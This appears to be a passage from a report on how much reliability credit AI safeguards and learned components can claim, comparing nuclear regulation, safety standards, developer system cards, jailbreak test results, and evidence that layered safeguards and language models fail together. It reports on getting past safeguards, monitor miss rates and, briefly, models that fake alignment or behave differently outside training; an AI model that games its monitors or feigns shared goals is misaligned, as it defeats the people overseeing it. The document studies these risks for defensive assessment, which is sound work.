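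Writing the requests artificially provides enough of them but does not make them independent. Suppose experts write 500 harmful requests and a language model rewords each one 1,000 times. If the classifier catches all 500,000, the formula gives a pfd of about 10^-5 at 99% confidence. But if the classifier tends to catch or miss all versions of a request together, the developer has in effect run only 500 tests, which support a pfd of about 10^-2. The pfd that the tests support probably lies between these figures, depending on how much the rewordings differ in ways that matter to the classifier.

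### When the judge makes mistakes

A request that gets past the classifier does harm only if the assistant gives a harmful answer, so the developer may test the two together. The developer then needs an oracle to decide whether each result is a failure, and at this scale the oracle will usually be another model, often called a judge.

Suppose the developer sends 46,050 representative harmful requests and the judge labels every result safe. The formula gives a pfd of 10^-4. If 1% of those labels are wrong, about 460 of the results were harmful answers and the true pfd is about 10^-2, a hundred times the claimed figure. Running more tests would not help, because 1% of the labels would still be wrong. The error is smaller if the classifier blocks most requests outright, because a blocked request produces no answer to mislabel. If it blocked nine requests in ten and 1% of the other labels were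 wrong, the pfd would be about 10^-3.

People could recheck a sample of the "safe" labels, but they would have to recheck 46,050 and find no mistakes to show with 99% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. With the same effort, they could have judged the original tests instead.

Measuring the judge's miss rate, the share of harmful answers that it labels safe, takes less work. The developer gives the judge answers that people have already confirmed to be harmful. If it catches all 459 of them, its miss rate is below 1% with 99% confidence. A miss rate of m multiplies the number of tests needed by about 1/(1 − m), so a 1% miss rate adds only about 460 tests to the 46,050.

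A judge that misses 1% of harmful answers hardly weakens the claim, but if 1% of all "safe" labels are wrong, the claim fails, because harmful answers must then be common.

The cheaper check works only if the confirmed answers resemble the ones that get through in practice. A judge and a classifier trained on similar data may miss the same kinds of answers, so the judge may do worst on the answers that get past the classifier. If it misses half of those, the developer needs about 92,000 tests, and if it misses nine in ten, about 460,000. If it misses every answer of some kind, no number of tests will reveal them.

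False alarms are easier to handle than missed failures. If the judge wrongly labels one safe result in 1,000 as harmful, people have only about 46 results to reread after 46,050 tests.

Human labels are uncertain too, especially for partly helpful answers. If experts disagree about one result in 200, they cannot tell whether the pfd is 10^-3 or 10^-4. The developer could count only flagrant help as failure, which would make the labels more reliable but exclude partial help from the pfd.

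### Which rates are within reach

For a fixed classifier and users who are not trying to defeat it, testing can readily support a failure rate of 10^-2. This takes 459 representative harmful requests, few enough for people to read every result. Supporting 10^-3 takes ten times as many, which a large developer could probably collect and label with serious effort.

To support a failure rate of 10^-4, the developer needs about 46,000 independent requests and a judge whose miss rate it has measured on the right kind of answer. This is possible in principle but doubtful for a classifier that reads free text, because requests are scarce and labels are uncertain. It is more feasible for a robot's vision model, because engineers can record what the camera sees and usually agree on whether a person is in the picture. However, 46,000 recordings of the same ten employees would not be 46,000 independent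 tests.

Testing alone will not support a failure rate of 10^-6 for either system, however cheap each test becomes. Strong prior evidence could narrow the gap, but it would have to come from a long record of reliable use in similar systems, which developers of AI safeguards have had little time to build.

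## What credit do learned components and AI safeguards get today?

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software has no separate reliability limit for machine learning. Its existing positions on software apply to AI, so its caution about claims below 10^-4 presumably covers trained networks too. This inference combines two passages, but it is supported by the task force's definition of software, which includes all data that determine how a computer carries out its calculations. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are such data.

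The task force's other positions would probably rule out a neural network before the 10^-4 limit became an issue. For the most important safety systems, the task force requires code that engineers can trace to the software requirements and verify against them, and a design whose execution is verifiable and predictable. In an ordinary program, an engineer can point to the line that trips the reactor at 350 degrees and to the requirement behind it, but nobody can do that with the weights of a large network. The task force accepts that alternative practices may sometimes suffice, but expects them to be difficult to justify.

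A supplier might instead offer a long service record, such as ten million hours of a vision model running in warehouses. The task force gives credit for such a record only if the functions and the pattern of inputs can be shown to be the same in the new installation. It generally gives no credit for experience outside safety applications unless very stringent conditions are met. Even then, the record counts only as extra testing, not as evidence of good design.

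### Why Adelard expects only modest claims

ONR commissioned two studies of these problems from Adelard, a London safety consultancy, which completed them in March 2026. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that the difficulties of justifying an AI component will probably limit the reliability an operator can claim for it, but gives no figure for the limit. Its reasons follow the two parts of ONR's procedure, production excellence and independent confidence building.

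Production excellence depends on a complete specification, so that each stage of development can catch the errors of the one before. Developers rarely have one for the tasks they give to AI. If they could write down exactly which images contain a person, an ordinary program could detect people. Training data takes the place of the specification, and it may not match what the designers meant. Errors are also hard to repair, because retraining changes the model's behaviour on all inputs and can introduce new errors far from the original. Development methods change so quickly that any account of good practice may soon be out of date.

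Independent confidence building is also harder. Analysts can still show that the program running the network will not crash, but they can often check the trained model itself only by comparing inputs with outputs. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as temperatures just above and below the trip point, and assume that the program behaves predictably between them. Adelard points out that AI models can fail far from any apparent boundary, and thinks that in many cases no amount of testing would give as much confidence as engineers expect for conventional software.

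This last argument is too strong if it is about numbers alone. Testers can cover only a tiny share of all possible images, but 459 successes on cases drawn at random from the operational profile still support a pfd of 10^-2 at 99% confidence. The weak point is that the profile may change. Adelard notes that a sensor may degrade or the plant's operation may change, and a model tuned to the old inputs may then do worse. Random testing can therefore support a modest claim for a component in stable surroundings, but it cannot guarantee that they will stay that way.

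ONR's existing guide would allow little reliability credit for an AI component that failed both parts of the procedure. The guide sets a limit of about 3 × 10^-1 for systems without a robust justification, and its reasoning does not exempt trained models. This is an inference, not a ruling by ONR. The companion study, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), suggests that, for AI, ONR consider replacing the two-part procedure with more detailed arguments about particular properties of a system.

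### A risk table without failure rates

The route map grades the risk of an AI component by how much its failures would affect safety and by whether anyone would notice them.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

A detectable failure is one that a conventional monitor or human supervisor would probably notice immediately or soon after. An undetectable failure is typically a plausible but wrong answer, which people may notice only when it starts to harm other parts of the plant.

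Risk tables usually combine the severity of a failure with its frequency. Adelard left frequency out because it may be hard to determine for an AI component. For example, nobody can easily estimate how often a model will meet an input unlike its training data and get it wrong. The frequency may also change when the developer retrains the model on operational data.

Because of this omission, a component that its developer shows to fail on one demand in 1,000 instead of one in ten stays in the same cell of the table and gets no credit there for the improvement. In that respect the table is stricter than a ceiling, which gives full credit for improvements up to the limit. But the table only ranks systems by the trust they require, and an operator would still have to justify the component in a safety case.

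The table doesn't entirely remove the need for numbers. A monitor that catches 99% of failures and one that catches 60% could both put a component in the "detectable" row, even though the second misses 40 times as many failures. Adelard lists how much monitors can reduce risk as a subject for further research.

A separate table grades risk as low if the AI only informs or advises people, medium if it has limited control, and high if it acts with full autonomy. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators took a similar approach in their joint paper of September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Its four-box model sorts AI uses by autonomy and by the significance of a failure. Adelard built on this model.

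### Simple limits around a learned part

If an operator can claim little reliability for the AI, the rest of the system has to contribute more to safety. Adelard describes three arguments an operator could make: that the system can tolerate the AI's failures, that other parts of the system will stop those failures from causing harm, and that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

The first argument is the simplest when it applies. Suppose an AI model adjusts coolant flow through a valve, and a mechanical stop keeps the valve within a range where every setting is safe. The model's failure rate then does not affect safety, so the operator needs no reliability credit for it. As Adelard observes, the same argument would hold for a random number generator, so the operator also has to show that the AI is useful.

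Where some outputs are dangerous, the operator needs monitors. Adelard distinguishes three kinds.

An environment monitor checks that the AI is working in conditions it can handle. It might switch a camera system off when the light falls below a set level. A monitor that recognises any image unlike the training data is much harder to build, because it depends on the same data as the AI and shares many of its weaknesses. Adelard advises operators not to rely heavily on these monitors at present.

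A health monitor checks an AI's internal state for signs of trouble, often using the model's confidence in its own answer. Adelard warns against treating this confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. A classifier confidence of 0.999 does not imply an error rate of 10^-3.

A behaviour monitor checks an AI component's output and blocks anything outside a fixed range. For example, it can keep a vehicle within a boundary or use an interlock to prevent certain valve positions. These monitors can be simple enough for engineers to justify by conventional means, but a narrow range gives up some of the benefits of AI.

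A monitor also needs a safe fallback for when it detects a problem. Usually no conventional program can take over the AI's task, so the fallback is likely to be a person. That person has to notice the problem in time and understand it, which may be difficult after months without problems.

The Adelard route map gives an order for introducing AI on this basis. It starts with uses that barely affect safety, such as predictive maintenance. Next come safety-related uses that monitors can bound, for which the operator needs only a modest reliability claim. One example is an AI model that can trip a system, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. Critical uses come last, and some may never be feasible. Adelard expects nuclear regulators to accept the first components for low-integrity uses in one to five years, and puts critical uses three to ten years away. It says the pace will depend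 on research and on industry's interest.

The safeguards around a general-purpose model have a similar layout. An input classifier does roughly the job of an environment monitor, a probe that reads the model's internal computations resembles a health monitor, and an output classifier resembles a behaviour monitor. The most important difference for credit is that a valve interlock is far simpler than the AI it restrains, while an output classifier is usually another trained model, and no fixed range separates safe text from dangerous text. Adelard allows for monitors that are themselves AI, preferably simpler and easier to explain, but only in a later and harder stage of its plan. A fixed list of the actions an agent may take is closer to the interlock, so a regulator who followed Adelard would have reason to give it more credit than a classifier.

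### What the sandbox tested

ONR has also discussed specific designs with industry in a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies explore a new technology with regulators before they apply for permission to use it. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on the seven-month project, in which regulators and four nuclear operators worked through mock safety arguments for two uses of AI. All the systems were narrow image-recognition models that would stop learning before they entered service.

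One use was weld inspection. At present a radiographer examines X-ray images for pores, cracks left by incomplete fusion and other defects that could let radioactive material leak. In the proposed system, one model separates clean images from those with defects, and another identifies which defects need action. The radiographer reviews every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of those the AI has cleared.

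The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect at 95% confidence. This is equivalent to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10^-1. By the formula for failure-free tests, testing on 29 actionable defects without a miss would be enough to support this claim. Testing on 46 with one miss would also be enough. A test set that small is feasible even though defects are rare in high-quality manufacturing.

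The target is harder to reach with two models because both must handle a defect correctly. If each handled 90% of actionable defects correctly and their errors were independent, the system would catch only 81%. Each would need to handle about 95% for the system to reach 90%. This is the opposite of layered defence, where either layer can prevent the harm.

The developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so the tests could measure missed defects but not false alarms on images of clean welds, which would make up most of the images in service.

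The other use was sorting and measuring nuclear waste. One proposed model uses video of sludge drops to estimate how runny the sludge is and recommends to an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two in three drops correctly. Qualified staff make the final decision.

Another model picks out particular items of waste, a job people now do by eye. It detects about 80% of them, whereas the manual process has made no classification errors. A gamma detector, which contains no AI, then checks the radioactivity of the items the model has identified.

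How much credit the gamma detector deserves depends on which items it checks. Suppose a batch contains 100 items of the kind the model looks for, and the model misses 20 of them. If the detector checks only the items the model picked out, it can correct false alarms, but all 20 missed items still go to the wrong place. If it checks the whole batch and misses one radioactive item in 100, the expected number of items missed by both is 0.2. ONR's description mentions only the items that the model has identified. A safety case that multiplied the model's miss rate by the detector's would therefore have to show that the detector also checks the items the model misses.

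ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with its existing framework, but said that whether they can meet safety requirements depends on the detailed design, and that the report is not a formal regulatory position. One stated aim of the government-funded project was to accelerate the use of AI, and ONR worked from limited information. Its conclusion is therefore good evidence that the rules leave room for AI in supporting roles, but weak evidence about how much reliability ONR would credit in a real application.

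The sandbox report sets no numerical ceiling on the credit for an AI component. Its figures are minimum performance targets. A target of 90% detection rules out a model that finds 85% of defects, but it doesn't prevent an operator from claiming 99.9% for a better one. ONR's approach is instead a discount that shrinks with evidence. It suggests strict controls where the AI's reliability is initially uncertain, and accepts that operators may relax some of them as experience accumulates.

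When ONR published the findings, it said it would formally review the project in a year, when the operators may have test results to discuss. In its summary of the Adelard studies, ONR noted that research had not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but it saw signs that suitable system designs may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

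### Machines, cars and aircraft

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, and its main general standard is IEC 61508. The report sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods to show they have the required properties, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It also grades uses of AI, from AI that makes safety decisions to AI that cannot affect safety.

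A technical report offers information and does not impose requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to contain them. The 2024 report does not cap the pfd a developer can claim. Its classes act more like an entry condition, because a developer has no recognised way to justify a component in the third class.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release. The manufacturer must argue that the AI is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. The document leaves numerical targets to the manufacturer and sets no general ceiling on reliability claims.

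European aviation guidance is more restrictive. Aircraft engineers assign each item of software or hardware an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expected to limit applications whose learned part includes items at level A or B, and planned to revisit the limit as experience grew. The restriction resembles a ceiling because it applies however good the test results are, but it limits what a component can be used for rather than the reliability figure an applicant can claim for it.

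| Source | Numerical cap on claims | Restriction by criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator Task Force | Extreme caution below 10^-4, for all software | Strictest positions apply to the most important systems |
| Adelard's proposals | None | Low-risk uses first, and some critical uses may be ruled out |
| ONR's sandbox | None | None fixed, but the uses had people or other checks behind the AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | Graded by technology and use |
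| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | Depends on the component's role in the vehicle |
| EASA concept paper | None | Expected limit at levels A and B |

Restricting what a component may be used for is easier than capping its reliability credit, because the regulator does not have to decide how reliable the component is. Such a restriction suits a component with a clear role, but a general-purpose model has no single role. The same assistant may draft a birthday message and then receive a question about a pathogen, so assigning the whole model to one level would treat either most of its uses too strictly or a few of them too loosely. Adelard judged in March 2026 that standards for AI were not yet mature enough to provide a solid foundation for assessing deployed systems.

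### What AI developers measure

Developers of general-purpose models publish system cards, which report the tests of a model and its safeguards. Some include figures similar to a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads conversations about biology and blocks dangerous ones. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours trying to obtain harmful help and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then ran the monitor's blocking rules on those conversations, and the monitor caught all but four, or 98.7%.

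The monitor missed 4 of the 309 cases in the test, or 1.3%, but that sample is too small to establish so low a rate with high confidence. Even if the conversations were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 2.9% at 95% confidence and 3.7% at 99%. They were probably not independent, since one red-teamer may have produced several conversations with the same trick. OpenAI also acknowledged that the exercise did not simulate attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them, and said it relied on additional human monitoring to address this.

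Anthropic published a larger test of its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a version of its Claude model. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so the classifiers stopped about 19 of every 20 attacks that got past the model's own refusals. The refusal rate for ordinary users rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in that sample.

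With 10,000 prompts, random error is small, but the prompts were artificial. The 4.4% figure is the failure rate for the mixture of attacks that Anthropic chose. A different mixture would give a different figure, and real attackers would concentrate on whichever attacks work.

The same test shows how a failure rate for one layer can mislead. The model's refusals alone failed on 86% of the prompts because these were designed to defeat refusals. The model would do far better on plain harmful requests. A developer who multiplied its low failure rate on those requests by the classifiers' failure rate on jailbreaks would be combining rates for two different kinds of demand. The 4.4% figure avoids this mistake because Anthropic tested the model and classifiers together.

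In 2025, Google's model cards for its Gemini 2.5 models reported some results as changes in the rate of unsafe answers compared with an earlier model. These figures show whether the new model did better or worse, but a reader cannot work out the actual failure rate from them. A regulator would need the underlying data to apply a ceiling.

Other tests measure how long it takes to get past safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues also measures safeguards by how much effort attackers need.

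### How the figures enter the decision to release

Developers decide whether safeguards are good enough under their own safety frameworks. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025 followed a common pattern. The developer tested whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, such as giving real help towards a biological weapon. If it had, the developer had to show that its safeguards were adequate before releasing the model.

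The frameworks described adequate safeguards qualitatively. Anthropic's framework required safeguards to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and listed the expected evidence, including a threat model, several layers of defence, red-teaming and rapid repair of weaknesses. Under OpenAI's, an internal advisory group reviewed the evidence on whether the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's required a governance body to review a safety case before a model with certain critical capabilities went into general use.

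None of these frameworks capped the reliability that a developer could claim for a safeguard. They also set no maximum pfd for a classifier or refusal system, so a developer could not fail simply by measuring a pfd of 5% instead of 1%. They did not require anyone to multiply the failure rates of successive layers or calculate an upper bound on yearly risk. The OpenAI and Anthropic tests described above measured safeguard performance but did not convert it into expected harm.

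These frameworks therefore set no ceiling on credit for AI safeguards, and they contained little that a ceiling would have directly changed. When a ceiling reduces the credit a nuclear operator can claim, the operator has to make up the difference elsewhere, because the total must meet a risk target. In the developers' frameworks, the block rates were one piece of evidence among several, and the decision rested on judgement. If a regulator had told OpenAI to assume that its monitor missed 10% of dangerous conversations instead of 1.3%, no calculation in the framework would have changed, though reviewers might have reached a different judgement.

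The ceilings that nuclear practice suggests would also have left the published rates unchanged, because 1.3% and 4.4% are both worse than 10^-2. A 10^-2 ceiling would start to matter if a developer measured a safeguard on easier requests and claimed 10^-3 or 10^-4, or if it multiplied several modest failure rates together to claim a very small one.

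## What would a ceiling do to safety cases built on several layers?

A developer with several safeguards can claim a very low failure rate without showing that any one of them is very reliable. Suppose an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier each miss one harmful request in 100. The developer can multiply the three rates (10^-2 × 10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-6) and claim that together the safeguards miss one harmful request in a million.

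Suppose a developer claims that three layers each fail on at most 1 request in 100 (10^-2), and that all three fail together on at most 1 in a million (10^-6). At 99% confidence, the combined claim would need about 4.6 million failure-free tests of the three layers together, compared with 1,377 for testing them separately to 10^-2. The developer avoids nearly all the testing by assuming that the layers fail independently, so that a request that has got past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. A ceiling of 10^-2 on each layer would not change the combined claim, because the developer claims no more than that for any layer.

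### Why some requests get past every layer

The assumption is wrong if some requests are harder than others for every layer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for programs that different people write to the same specification. They imagined a large population of programmers. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of those programmers whose program would give the wrong answer. If someone picks two programmers at random, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)^2. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

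P(both fail) = average of θ^2 = (average of θ)^2 + variance of θ.

Plain multiplication gives the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programmers who never speak to each other can therefore still write programs that tend to fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the coins share the same condition and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 0.5 × 0.4^2 + 0.5 × 0.6^2 = 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the coins were independent. One tails makes the 60% condition more likely, which makes a second tails more likely.

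The effect is small for the coins because 40% and 60% are close together. Harmful requests may differ much more. Suppose that 99% of them are easy to recognise and each layer misses these with probability 0.001. The other 1% are hard, and each layer misses these with probability 0.9. The hard ones might be questions about a pathogen in exactly the words a vaccine researcher would use, so that nothing in the text gives the user away. Then

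- one layer misses 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00999, or about 1%
- three layers together miss 0.99 × 0.001^3 + 0.01 × 0.9^3 = 0.00729, or about 0.73%.

Each layer has the 1% miss rate that the developer measured, but the three together miss about 7,300 times as many requests as multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The first layer stops nearly all the easy requests, so nine in ten of the requests it misses are hard. The second layer misses 81% of the requests that reach it, and the third misses 90%. It would take 44 such layers to bring the joint miss rate below 10^-4.

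These proportions are only an illustration. Eckhardt and Lee also had little data on how difficulty varies, and chose their examples to show the range of possible effects. In one example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of the programs to fail. Five programs that vote on the answer still reduce the failure rate of a single program by only about two orders of magnitude, whereas they would reduce it by more than five orders if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below 10^-9 takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed under independence.

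In a majority vote, extra programs can increase the failure rate if most of the programs are wrong about the same inputs. AI safeguards in series avoid this problem because any one of them can stop a request, so another layer never lets more harm through, though it does add false alarms.

### Putting a number on shared failures

Analysts who model a whole plant rarely know how difficulty varies across inputs. They often use the beta-factor method instead, which assumes that a fixed share β of each system's failures is common to all of them. If n layers each have a pfd of p, then

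P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

If each of three layers misses one request in 100 (p = 10^-2) and a tenth of those misses are common to all three (β = 0.1), the shared misses contribute 10^-3 to the combined miss rate and the independent misses contribute less than 10^-6. Together, the layers miss about one request in 1,000.

| Layers, each with a pfd of 10^-2 | Independent failures | 10% shared failures | 1% of requests hard for every layer |
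|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 | 1.0 × 10^-2 |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 8.1 × 10^-3 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 7.3 × 10^-3 |
| 5 | 10^-10 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 5.9 × 10^-3 |

When layers share failures, the second layer brings nearly all the benefit of adding layers. The joint pfd also depends almost entirely on β, so an analyst who chooses 0.01 instead of 0.1 gets a value ten times lower without any change to the safeguards.

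Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues, in *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, describe how the nuclear supplier AREVA chose β for its protection computers. They treat redundant channels that run the same software as completely dependent (β = 1). For functions that are similar but not identical, they recommend a value between 0.1 and 0.001, depending on how far the functions share inputs, algorithms and the sequence of data they process. They acknowledge that choosing the value takes expert judgement because hard data are scarce.

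By those criteria, AI safeguards would belong at the top of the range or above it. An input classifier and a refusing model read the same request, usually with the same kind of neural network, and their developers may have trained them on overlapping examples. AREVA could also cite 250 million hours of operation without a common software failure in its main processing modules, a record that no AI safeguard has. A β of 0.1 is therefore a fairly generous assumption for AI. In the illustration with hard requests, three layers share about 73% of their failures.

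### Do separately written programs fail together?

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random cases and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

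Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

The counts for particular pairs show that a program's individual failure rate reveals little about how well it would back up another program. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs also failed on all of them, although independence predicts only 0.3 joint failures for that pair. Another Virginia program failed on 53 cases, and the same Irvine program got all 53 right. On these cases, the Irvine program would have caught every failure of the second Virginia program and none of the first's.

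In a preliminary analysis, about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One such fault arose when the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them is 180 degrees when measured at the middle point and zero when measured at an end point. More than one programmer allowed for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear.

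The programs in the experiment were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson concluded that the technique may deliver less reliability than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless.

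Later work found a similar pattern. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, review a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Programs in different languages failed in more varied ways, but the benefit of using several programs shrank as the individual programs became more reliable. This makes it harder to reach a very low pfd by combining systems that are already good. Ashmore and colleagues note that hobby programmers and students wrote the programs in these studies, so professional teams might do better or worse.

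Joint failures have also occurred in service. In June 2020, the three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other failure of this kind.

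### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Most AI safeguards are trained models, so studies of programmers are only indirect evidence about them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

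On the leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If a developer replaces its classifiers with better ones, their errors may therefore overlap more.

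A safety case that relies on two safeguards needs an estimate of how often both miss the same harmful request. Measuring how often they agree when both are wrong doesn't provide this. A safeguard can miss a harmful request only by letting it through, so two safeguards that both miss it always agree.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model got 9.5% of them wrong, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6%, so adding the other 14 models cut the failure rate by a factor of six. If the models' errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong together on about one question in 33,000 even if each had been wrong half the time, compared with the actual one in 60 or so. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of the questions that all 15 missed.

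The researchers' own conclusion was about voting. A majority vote of the 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, worse than the best single model. That result matters less for safeguards in series, because they do not vote.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. It was just as high without questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. According to earlier research, the correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

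If two safeguards each miss 1% of requests and their misses have correlation r, the fraction of requests that both miss is 0.0001 + 0.0099r. If r were 0.77, both would miss about 0.77% of requests. If r were 0.1, as for the least similar human forecasters, both would miss about 0.11%, nearly the same as in the beta-factor method with 10% shared failures. Correlations between forecasters cannot be applied directly to safeguards, though, because three forecasters who all give an event a 70% chance have identical errors if it does not happen, even if none of them made a mistake.

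None of these studies measured how often safeguards miss the same harmful requests. Together they make it implausible to start by assuming that safeguards fail independently, but they don't provide a value of β for a safety case.

### Shared weaknesses in training methods

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for weaknesses shared by seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They analysed each method against seven conditions under which it might fail. Three of the methods are easy to add to current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers; a variant that uses ratings from another AI model; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

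All three share five vulnerabilities. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing it, which makes the feedback unreliable. A model may also make extreme or sudden gains in capability, misbehave broadly after later training on a narrow task, or tend to behave well in training but differently elsewhere. Developers use this kind of feedback for refusal training, so another round of it would do little against these weaknesses.

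Some methods share far fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, only bad behaviour outside the training conditions clearly defeats both. They suggest more research on combining the two, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

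Dung and Mai's analysis is exploratory and includes no measured failure rates. Two methods that share a failure condition might both fail under it, but they don't always. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and access controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising partly because these differ so much from training methods. It is most useful as a list of possible causes of joint failure to check before multiplying two methods' failure rates.

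### One safety case under four rules

Suppose an AI assistant receives 10,000 harmful requests a year, and the developer has good evidence that each of the same three layers as before misses no more than 1% of them. An unprotected demand is then a request that receives a harmful answer. The number of unprotected demands predicted in the safety case depends on the rule for combining the layers.

| Rule | Credit for the whole set | Unprotected demands a year |
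|---|---|---|
| Multiply the three figures | 10^-6 | 0.01 |
| Assume 10% shared failures | 10^-3 | 10 |
| Cap all learned layers together at 10^-2 | 10^-2 | 100 |
| The same cap, plus an unlike barrier credited with 10^-1 | 10^-3 | 10 |

If the developer multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, it expects one unprotected demand in 100 years. The cap in the table is a group ceiling, which limits the total credit for all the learned layers, however many there are. Under this rule, the estimate for the same safeguards with the same test results is 100 unprotected demands a year, or about two a week. If 1% of requests were as hard for every layer as in the earlier illustration, the real number would be 73 a year. The group ceiling would then be slightly pessimistic, and the rule that assumes 10% of failures are shared would understate the harm about sevenfold.

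Nuclear regulators apply the same idea when they refuse to let operators claim high reliability by combining several less reliable computers. The figure of 10^-2 is an assumption here, and no AI regulator has set it as a limit. It is roughly what a developer can show by testing a single layer on requests that people have checked.

The beta-factor rule with 10% shared failures and the group ceiling with an unlike barrier both give 10 unprotected demands a year. The beta-factor figure depends on an expert's opinion of how similar the three layers are. The group ceiling needs no such opinion about the learned layers and relies instead on a separate barrier, whose workings an inspector can examine. Multiplying the group's figure by the barrier's is also easier to defend. Sizewell B's safety case similarly relied on its secondary protection system being simple hardware.

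### Where the effort would go

Suppose the developer adds a fourth classifier with a 1% miss rate. If the miss rates are simply multiplied, the predicted number of unprotected demands falls from 0.01 a year to 0.0001. Under the group ceiling, the prediction stays at 100 a year. The developer gets no credit for the extra layer but still has to accept its false alarms, so it would do better to spend the money on a barrier that does not depend on a model's judgement of the request.

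One such barrier is an identity check. Suppose 100 people would each send 100 of the 10,000 harmful requests, and the check keeps out 90 of those people. The remaining ten send 1,000 requests, and the learned layers, at the group ceiling, miss ten of these, as in the table. But people who would send many harmful requests may also try harder to get an account. If the ten who get through send half of the 10,000 requests, 5,000 still arrive and about 50 get past the learned layers. The check has then kept out 90% of the people but only 50% of the requests, so its credit should be 0.5, not 0.1. A developer would need evidence about which people get through as well as how many.

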